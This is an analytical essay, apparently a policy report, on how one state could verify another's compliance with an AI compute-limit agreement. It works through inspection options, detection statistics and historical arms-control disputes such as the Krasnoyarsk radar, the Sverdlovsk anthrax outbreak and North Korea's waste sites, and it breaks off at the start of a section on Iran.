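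The ten-year estimate deserves the most scrutiny. One reader of the scenario asked why a covert project would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about a year from finishing when the deal began, especially since the plan would publish most algorithmic discoveries and the covert project could use them. The forecasters replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. One contributor estimates that a covert project could use 38% of the world's AI progress if all training code and algorithms were public, compared with 7% if auditors kept them sealed. To limit how much publication helps a covert project, the plan slows algorithmic progress and gets most of its gains from more compute, which cannot leak. If the forecasters have overestimated the importance of compute and the covert project needs two years instead of ten, many of the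 slow methods will take too long.

The scenario gives the covert project less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might want the agreement mainly because it slows the United States, and might run a covert project on the side whatever its chance of winning. The reader seems right about the incentive, since a state that already benefits from the deal loses little by cheating if it expects to escape detection. But that incentive does not make the covert project more likely to succeed. One of the plan's contributors is less optimistic than the scenario, and puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force a response, at around 20%.

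Smuggling gives a rough check on whether Plan A's covert stock of half a million chips is realistic. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. Evading American export controls is easier than evading inspectors inside China, but the estimate suggests that a stock as large as Plan A's might be moved unnoticed.

### Three inspections or seven

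Even with good estimates of all these quantities, State A would have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley illustrates this with the talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three visits a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

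The number of inspections made a practical difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviet Union had 50 ambiguous tremors a year, that one of them was a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited its site. Three inspections a year would catch the test 6% of the time, and seven would catch it 14% of the time. Over five years with one test each year, the chance of catching at least one would be 27% with three inspections a year and 53% with seven. If better seismology cut the ambiguous tremors to ten a year, three inspections would have a 30% chance of catching that year's test, which is better than seven inspections would manage with 50 tremors. Whether 30% is enough depends on how much harm one secret test would do, how much a government fears being caught, and what else the inspectors might learn on site.

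According to Daley, Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, concludes that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate, because political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some of them use real uncertainty strategically. Her example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction, containment and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of the technique and the consequences of getting caught.

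Daley expects the same contest over compute. Someone will always be able to describe another way to cheat, so a demand for certainty can kill an agreement while looking like an engineering requirement. A government that wants to leave could make the same demand. Plan A is also vulnerable to this, although it is designed for states that do not trust each other. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes, and that many of the verification systems do not yet exist.

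Adequacy is partly a technical question, because evidence can rule out positions on both sides. At the assumed speed, State B would need almost eight years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run on 1,000 chips, so an opponent is wrong to claim that it could secretly finish one before the next election. With 500,000 declared chips, State B could start and finish several such runs between monthly visits, so a supporter is wrong to say that the visits would give timely warning. Staged violations can also show that a device detects far less than its designers promised. Such evidence narrows the range of reasonable disagreement, and a government that wants to stay or leave for other reasons then has to defend a position within it.

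Agreeing on the assumptions in advance would help. Daley suggests testing proposed ways of cheating against threat models that both sides have already accepted, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. For the two-state agreement, that would mean writing down how large an undeclared run State A must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. State A might, for example, ask for a 90% chance of finding a hidden site with 100,000 chips before it could complete a run. The 90% would still be a political choice, but any later claim that verification had become inadequate could be judged against it.

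### When the rule stops tracking the danger

All of this assumes that crossing the threshold is what matters. As developers find better algorithms and data, a given amount of computing produces a more capable model, so the threshold gradually becomes a less accurate measure of risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own limit. They expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP when an agreement begins to be more capable, perhaps much more, than models trained with the same amount today.

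Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP when the agreement was signed would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. State B could train it on 10,000 chips in 32 days without declaring anything, because the run would be far below the threshold. State A's monitoring might detect every violation and still give no warning, since this run would not violate the agreement.

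The MIRI draft allows the parties to lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, but shorter runs could then cross it. If the parties lowered it to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 100,000 chips could cross it in about three days instead of 29, and State A would lose the week it previously had for a useful alarm. As algorithms improve, State A therefore has to choose between a rule that misses the danger and one that is harder to enforce in time. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from more computing at the time of use, without a new training run. He regards training compute as reasonable to monitor in the near term, but not permanently.

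The other option is to slow algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft would do this by restricting research, whereas Plan A would use safety regulation and keep research public. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one critic argued that this approach leaves the main danger in place, because researchers who are free to share ideas will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted legal limits on spreading such discoveries. Another participant thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a breakthrough, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

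Keeping an extremely efficient algorithm secret from the public would not solve State A's problem either. If inspectors from both countries sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of the algorithm. As one reply pointed out, each could then run it on a small number of chips without the other being able to tell.

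## Ways to raise detection before leaving

When State A's confidence falls below the standard it set, it can try to raise the detection probability before it gives anything up. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause of the suspected computers and finally partial penalties. Older treaties add other options, such as inspections at short notice. The table lists these options for the two-state agreement in rough order of intrusiveness. The times are estimates, since nobody has yet taken these steps under an AI agreement.

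| Step | Who must consent | What it can reveal | Time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | State B, by answering | An innocent explanation | Days | State B lies, and learns what State A has noticed |
| Joint commission | Both, through a standing body | Misread rules, technical faults | Weeks | Talks drag on |
| Extra data | State B | Gaps between chips, power and declared work | Days to weeks | State B doctors the logs |
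| More frequent sampling | Nobody, if the agreement allows a range | False entries in existing records | Days | The records leave out the secret work |
| Added sensors | State B, after both sides vet the devices | Power use, network traffic | Months | Tampering, or readings that also fit innocent work |
| Visit by invitation | State B, which picks the time and route | Chips, wiring, cooling | Days to weeks | State B clears up first |
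| Challenge inspection | State B, in advance, by signing | Conditions at a site State A picks | Hours to days | Wrong site, or refusal |
| Temporary halt | State B, unless the agreement requires it | Little directly, but work at the site stops | Hours | The work moves elsewhere |

State A can also make more use of methods that don't need State B's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five such methods: satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. State B could respond by putting a data centre underground or inside a power plant, or by buying chips through shell companies.

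An agreement could discourage this by banning concealment. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found seven such bans, all in bilateral treaties. Under such a ban, State A would not have to prove what a hidden building contained, because hiding it would itself be a violation.

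### Starting with a question

A private question takes little effort and lets State B correct an honest mistake without being publicly accused. But asking reveals some of what State A saw. If State A asks about a particular power line, State B learns that the line is visible and can hide the next one.

Without a deadline, State B could also put off answering. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state asked about its compliance must reply within 10 days and explain how its answer resolves the doubt. The questioner can also go through the Executive Council, which oversees compliance day to day. The council has 24 hours to forward the question and another 24 to pass back the reply. If the reply is inadequate, a group of experts can examine the evidence, and after 60 days the questioner can request a special session of all the members.

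Even these deadlines would be too slow for a large AI cluster. Under the earlier assumptions, a threshold run on 100,000 chips took 29 days, and State A needed 21 days to inspect, decide and respond. A formal question could add 12 days, bringing the total to 33, so the alarm would have to come four days before the run began. State A would do better to ask the question and prepare an inspection at the same time. The convention allows this, since a state can request an inspection without first seeking clarification.

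The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, has usually preferred the gentler steps. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, more than two years after the convention took effect. The OPCW avoided calling this non-compliance and offered the late states help with their laws and paperwork. That approach suits a government that lacks lawyers or staff, but it would do little about a secret training run. Trapp also finds that the serious cases, above all the use of chemical weapons in Syria, divided the organisation.

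### Looking harder at one site

If the answer leaves doubts, State A can concentrate its effort on the suspected site. Baker and colleagues suggest temporarily increasing random sampling there to a level that would be too expensive to maintain everywhere. In the earlier example, ten times as many checks raised the chance of finding a false record from 26% to 95%. The disruption caused by extra checks also gives State B a reason to keep its records in order.

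Sensors could add evidence that does not come from State B's records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters that detect tampering and monitors of the traffic between chips, both of which engineers could fit to existing data centres. But these devices cannot show what the chips are computing. State A would have to estimate total computing from the readings and compare it with State B's declaration, and this comparison can make an honest operator look guilty.

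Suppose State A assumes that the chips at a site achieve 50% of their peak speed, but State B's engineers manage only 40%. On 100,000 H100s, the gap between expected and actual computation would reach 10^26 FLOP, a full threshold run, in about 116 days. Baker and colleagues propose reducing such false alarms by using realistic estimates of what operators achieve, or by giving the less efficient side technical help.

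A halt is the most disruptive step, but it can restore lost warning time. Suppose the alarm comes on day 15 of the 29-day run, when State A has 14 days left but needs 21: a week each to inspect, deliberate and respond. If State B stops the site at once and keeps it stopped during the inspection and deliberation, State A will still have 14 days left and need only seven to respond. This works only if State B has not copied the half-trained model to another site.

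The cost depends on how many chips State B has to stop. At $2 an hour for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, idling 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost $67 million. Idling 2 million for the same period would cost $1.3 billion, not counting the effect on customers who lost service. It therefore seems reasonable to include a halt at one site in an agreement, but State B would have good reason to resist a national one.

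### What repeated checks add

Repeating a weak check makes detection much more likely, provided that each attempt is independent. If one check has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, five have an 83% chance of detecting it at least once (1 − 0.7^5).

Checks that share a blind spot raise the chance of detection less than independent checks do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that State B has hidden its cluster underground, where satellite images cannot show it. If the cluster is not hidden this way, each image has a 50% chance of revealing it. One image then has a 30% chance of revealing the cluster, but no number of images can raise that chance above 60%.

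| Number of checks | Detection if independent | Detection with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

After five images, a sixth would raise the total chance of detection only from 58% to 59%. A different method with an independent 30% chance of detection, such as interviews with construction workers, would raise the total to 71%. State A should therefore ask how State B might have defeated the earlier checks, and choose a next check that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

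Adding checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest State B will face at least one false alarm 23% of the time. This is another reason to prefer one well-chosen check to several more of the same kind.

### Inspections at short notice

The challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the strongest inspection right in an existing treaty. Any member may demand one at any place under another member's control, declared or not. The member making the demand must supply the information behind its suspicion. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border.

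The voting rule favours inspection, which goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority of all the council's members and a finding that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused have no vote.

Once the team arrives, the inspected state must give it enough access to establish the relevant facts, but may protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the convention. The inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received. The council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay part of the cost.

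The IAEA itself starts a special inspection when it decides that a state's information is inadequate. A British minister told the UK Parliament in 1992 that these inspections have no fixed notice period and that the agency must first consult the state. In urgent cases, the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay. For an AI agreement, consultation without a deadline would be a serious weakness, since a cluster can do a great deal of computation during the talks.

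Neither tool has been used much. The OPCW reported in 2003 that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. That was still true in 2021, and no later request is publicly known.

Special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are rare, but sources disagree on how many there have been. Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, counts only two attempts, one in Romania in 1992 to examine past plutonium experiments and one that North Korea refused in 1993. Heinonen used to run the agency's inspections, which makes his count more credible. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported in January 1992, before either of these, that the agency had made about half a dozen special inspections in the previous 20 years. The newspaper may have included extra visits to sites that states had already declared.

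Other short-notice visits are much more common. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement many states have with the IAEA, gives inspectors short-notice access and lets them take environmental samples (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Hiroshima for Peace records 140 visits under the protocol, which the agency calls "complementary accesses", in a single reporting period as pandemic restrictions eased. Governments seem to tolerate intrusive visits better when a visit does not imply guilt. State A and State B could therefore give each other a yearly quota of short-notice visits that need no stated reason.

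### Why states hesitate to accuse

To request a challenge inspection, a country has to accuse another and show some of its evidence. If that evidence came from an agent or an intercepted message, the accused country could then trace the source. In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection.

The accuser also risks finding nothing. Suppose State A puts the probability of cheating at 40%, and an inspection would find proof half the time if State B were cheating. After a clean inspection, State A should still put the probability at 25%. But other governments may treat State B as cleared, and State A will find its next accusation harder to make.

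When an inspection power is rarely used, people can become even less likely to use it. Heinonen writes that the IAEA's board decided in the early 1990s that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", and some people came to see them as a good option in theory that nobody would ever need. He argues that the board meant that the need seldom arises because most states cooperate. In 2010 he wanted a special inspection in Syria, where inspectors had found uranium particles at a bombed site and the government was restricting access.

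Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that states don't use formal challenges when a great power backs the violator. Syria's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention fits this conclusion. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

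### Inspections that no state has to request

A monitoring system could trigger an inspection automatically when it detects an anomaly in computing, so that no government would have to accuse another. This was one proposal from a research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with treaty data for two days. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a global network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any data operators volunteered.

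This was designed for a treaty with many members, but it might help two rivals even more. Any request from State A looks like hostility or spying to State B, and no third country can make the request instead. A rule that both accepted in advance would be easier to defend at home.

They don't specify how sensitive the triggers should be, though the scheme depends on it. Suppose State B has 50 declared sites, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of setting off a false alarm, perhaps because a cooling pump fails or a company rushes out a product. State A would then get about 18 false alarms a year. If State B has a 10% chance of cheating in any year and the system detects 80% of violations, State A can expect one genuine alarm every 12 or 13 years, and more than 200 false ones in the same period.

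Requiring two anomalies at the same site on the same day, one in power use and one in network traffic, would greatly reduce false alarms if the two were independent. With the same error rates for each, a false alarm would occur about once in 55 years and a genuine alarm about once in 16 years, since detection would fall to 64%. In practice the improvement would be smaller because the two signals would often move together, as when a rushed product launch raises both power use and traffic.

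Even false alarms have some value to State A, because every visit is a chance to look around. State A may therefore press for sensitive triggers, while State B presses for insensitive ones. State B could also set off alarms deliberately until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously. Each alarm also needs experts to investigate it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors.

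A sensible compromise would be for one anomaly to trigger an automatic request for data, with a short deadline. An inspection would follow if State B missed the deadline or a second, different kind of evidence also suggested a violation. This would spare State A from making an accusation and spare State B about 18 pointless inspections a year. It would add a few days' delay, which State A could accept for a run on 10,000 chips but perhaps not for one on 100,000.

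### Access that reassures and access that exposes

With all the cooperative steps, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose argument Daley summarises, use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when satellites cannot show whether the rival is complying and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

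Suppose State A can check one of State B's sites in two ways. Reading the electricity meter gives it a 30% chance of catching a secret run and exposes almost nothing. Reading the full schedule of computing jobs gives it a 90% chance but exposes every military project. If State A insists on at least a 60% chance and State B refuses to expose any military work, neither method is acceptable to both, and they may fail to agree even though both would prefer a verified deal to none.

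Data centres that serve both companies and the armed forces are a hard case of this kind. Suppose State B runs 50,000 chips in one building and uses 10,000 of them for intelligence analysis. If inspectors may examine all the chips, State A learns about State B's intelligence work. If the agreement exempts the 10,000, State B in effect has an undeclared site inside a declared one, with enough chips to finish a threshold run in 289 days.

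The conflict can also get worse over time. Daley describes a loop in which the inspected state fears spying and restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Better analysis does not necessarily break the loop, because software that finds a secret run in the data may find other secrets too. State B also has to consider what future software could extract from data State A has stored.

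### How far the exposure can shrink

One way to protect secrets during verification is to release only the answer to an agreed question. In the most limited version Baker and colleagues describe, a compliance test would output a single yes or no. A year of daily answers would total 365 bits, far too few to contain a copy of a model. But if the answer is no, State A cannot tell whether the cause is a software fault or a violation, so it has to ask for more information, which weakens the protection. A few kilobytes of output might identify the cause but could also leak an algorithm.

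Such tests also need computers that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board shares the doubts about confidential computing, and suggests that the parties build and guard neutral data centres together. Harack includes a similar facility in a scheme that he thinks states could have working within a few years if they made a serious effort. Experts disagree much more about building verification into the hardware. According to the board, their views range from thinking it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible.

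Under managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, State B could cover its screens and labels in the shared building while inspectors counted chips and examined the wiring. This does not depend on trusted computers. The IAEA's standard safeguards terms require the agency to protect industrial secrets that its inspectors come across.

Checking how chips are connected may be more useful than checking what they compute. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into fixed sets that are impractical for training. If State B divided its 10,000 intelligence chips into ten isolated groups of 1,000, a training run at the threshold would take one group almost eight years. Inspectors could confirm the division without learning what the chips were analysing, although they would need seals or return visits to ensure nobody reconnected the groups. This seems the most promising approach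 for military chips, if the military can do its work on small clusters.

State B may still worry about what the monitoring devices record. Daley wants an agreement to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Baker and colleagues borrow a practical version from the IAEA. Inspectors read the devices' logs on site while the owner supervises, and the owner opens a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions.

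A state that controls what leaves its site can hold back evidence, and cryptographic fingerprints would not stop State B from leaving something out of the records. Daley also concedes that no such safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which is far less than protecting a whole agreement against a hostile government would require.

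State B could avoid part of the problem by moving the intelligence work to a separate building, which would let inspectors examine the commercial chips much more freely. Harack lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a good practice. The intelligence chips would still need their own rule, such as a limit on their number or on how State B connects them.

### Withholding something until questions are answered

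If State B will not cooperate, State A can withhold something State B wants until it does. State A might stop giving advance notice of its training runs, or close part of its market to State B's AI companies. The United States withheld some data from Russia in this way under New START, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Trapp explains that members of the chemical convention can collectively limit the rights and privileges of a state that has failed to correct a violation, until it does.

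Withholding data puts pressure on State B only if State B values the data, and it may lead State B to withhold data in return. Suppose State B cuts its own reports, and State A's chance of detecting cheating falls from 80% to 50%. With a 10% prior probability of cheating and a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability that State B is cheating when no alarm sounds more than doubles, from 2.3% to 5.5%, leaving State A with more doubt than before it withheld data. State B would also know less about State A, which could make both governments more inclined to prepare for the worst.

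Restricting market access leaves the monitoring in place, but some kinds of trade also provide information. If State A stops selling chips to State B, it loses the customer records that help it count State B's chips. State B may then build more chips of its own, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to evade checks based on customs data. Restricting State B's software or cloud services would put pressure on it without losing those records.

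Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a state cannot go unpunished for a series of small violations, none of which State A can prove. These penalties would also fall on an honest state with faulty equipment. State A could limit the harm by choosing a penalty it can reverse quickly and stating exactly what State B must provide to end it. For example, if State B supplied the missing power records for one site, its companies would regain access to the market the next day.

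## Cases in which states pressed for more access

Governments have faced State A's problem before, and in five cases they pressed for more evidence instead of leaving. Two of these cases ended with the suspicion resolved. In a third, they gained some access before progress stalled. In a fourth, the pressure led the suspected state to give notice that it was leaving. The fifth, the dispute with Iran, is still unresolved.

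### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against missiles. Such a defence would need large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood roughly 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet land.

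The evidence was unusually good. Analysts could measure the radar's position and direction from the photographs, and it closely resembled radars that the Soviet Union used for early warning. But the photographs could not prove its purpose. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. In his January 1984 report to Congress, Ronald Reagan called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and he dropped the qualification in his next report, in February 1985.

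The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's private forum for complaints. It wanted the radar torn down more than it wanted a visit. The Soviet government nevertheless let three members of Congress and a group of experts tour the unfinished site in September 1987. The congressmen were not convinced that an incomplete radar was already a violation, but the Reagan administration disagreed. The visit did little to settle the argument about the radar's purpose, since both sides had seen the same building.

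The Soviet Union stopped construction that October, but it wanted concessions over American radars in Greenland and Britain, which it also considered violations. The United States refused, and in 1988 it said it would conclude no new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In September 1989, six years after the discovery, the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated, without conditions. On 23 October Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

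Two Soviet insiders, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later wrote that officials had known the site was illegal when they chose it. A legal site further north would have cost much more to build on. Americans who saw the radar as the start of a nationwide defence were therefore right that it was a violation, but Soviet officials probably chose the site to save money.

### Nuclear tests that looked too large

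In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified it for 16 years, though both said they would respect the limit. American officials came to suspect that some Soviet tests exceeded it. In a 1984 report, President Reagan acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous but called several tests a "likely violation".

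The evidence came from seismometers outside the Soviet Union. A larger explosion produces a stronger seismic signal, and seismologists convert the signal's magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The United States had many such explosions at its own test site in Nevada, where a standard version of the formula is

magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

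The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that carries the signal better. A formula that seismologists later fitted to that site is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that number into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American agencies knew about the difference and corrected for it, but scientists disagreed about the size of the correction. An analyst who allowed for only half of the gap would still get about 260 kilotons and wrongly see a serious violation.

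Random error added to the problem. If 95% of estimates fell within a factor of two of the true yield, and the Soviet Union carried out 20 tests at 130 kilotons each, about seven would appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. If the method were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, about three still would. Analysts should therefore have expected a few estimates above the limit from a country that tested just below it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the estimates as a whole were consistent with Soviet compliance.

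More seismometers abroad could have reduced the random error, but the mistaken correction would have affected them all. Fixing it required measuring a Soviet explosion by another method and comparing the result with the seismic estimate. Under the 1974 treaty, the two sides were to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification. The United States held off ratifying because it considered the treaty hard to verify, so it did not receive the data that would have made verification easier.

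The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes it. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. This would have put American technicians at Soviet test sites before an explosion, and Soviet officials preferred to rely on seismology. In 1986 they let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk.

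The two governments then agreed on a joint experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each side used both methods, and the results supported the seismologists who had argued for a large correction. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990, which gave each side the right to measure, on the other's territory, tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had held its last test, so American technicians never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

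State A could make the same mistake if it misjudged how efficiently State B's chips ran, and further readings would repeat the error. The two states could guard against this with a joint experiment of their own before any dispute arose. State B would do a training run whose size both sides knew, and State A would check whether the estimate from its power meters and network monitors matched that size.

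### An outbreak and a hidden weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Rumours of an accident at a military laboratory reached the West within months. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government said that people had eaten contaminated meat.

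The American evidence consisted of reports from émigrés, intelligence on the military site and doubts about whether bad meat could cause such an outbreak. It did not convince Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the US government had consulted, and for years he thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. He changed his mind after he was able to investigate in Russia in 1992 and 1993. His team worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line. The access that resolved the question came 13 years after the deaths, and after Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had acknowledged that the military was to blame.

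The outbreak was a small sign of the biggest biological weapons programme in history, which the Soviet Union ran behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the programme and that the convention played no part in detecting it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to bring out a detailed account, defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force.

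That delay is one of the few pieces of evidence on how well insiders provide warning. If the programme employed about 30,000 people throughout those years, it produced one such defector in some 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.5% chance of producing one in two years. The comparison is crude, because the Soviet Union controlled travel, whereas AI engineers can usually move between countries and employers. But it is a reason not to assume that a large secret programme must leak. News of the outbreak came out far sooner, probably because a whole city had seen the effects. Under a transparency agreement, a serious AI incident that harmed the public might likewise be easier to discover than the project behind it.

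Pasechnik told the American and British governments of specific places to ask about. They raised the matter with Gorbachev's government in 1990, but kept it private, partly to avoid damaging him or the other arms talks. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts denied doing any weapons work and kept them out of some areas. But the experts saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, and they left more suspicious.

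After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement that became known as the trilateral process. It allowed visits to non-military biological sites at any time, with samples, interviews and recordings, and each side would open comparable sites to the others. The three governments would then work out rules for military sites.

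Western teams visited Russian non-military sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams soon made return visits to sites in the United States and Britain, including pharmaceutical plants, whose owners had no connection with the dispute and had trade secrets to protect. The talks on military sites then stalled, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never got into the Russian military laboratories that worried them most. The US State Department has said since 2021 that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

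Wasil and colleagues note that the United States, for its part, rejected a proposed verification method for the convention because the method might expose proprietary information.

### North Korea and the two waste sites

In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the mix of isotopes indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. It could therefore have had more plutonium than it admitted, though the samples did not show how much.

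American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Waste from earlier plutonium separation would help inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The agency's board looked at the photographs later that month and gave North Korea another month to comply.

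On 12 March, 31 days after Blix's request, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the NPT. It complained of American and South Korean military exercises and accused the IAEA of serving the United States. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea in May to reconsider. Talks with the United States produced a joint statement on 11 June, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect.

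The dispute about access continued. In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about the reactor's past. The United States began to seek sanctions and reviewed its military options. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

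North Korea did not have to open the two waste sites until the new reactors were well advanced, and it never opened them. The United States had in effect accepted a delay in learning about past plutonium production in order to stop further production. This was a reasonable trade while it lasted, because inspectors monitored spent fuel that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. A similar deal between State A and State B would freeze and monitor the known data centres without establishing how many chips State B had hidden. State A would need to judge whether the hidden chips were dangerous by themselves.

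The framework collapsed after October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme. Fuel oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and said this would take effect the next day because only one day of the old notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

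### Iran from 2021 to the 2025 strikes

The pressure on Iran for access has a longer history. Wasil and colleagues describe how an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, which led to inspections, UN sanctions and eventually the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its programme and much more monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, the year after the United States left the deal.

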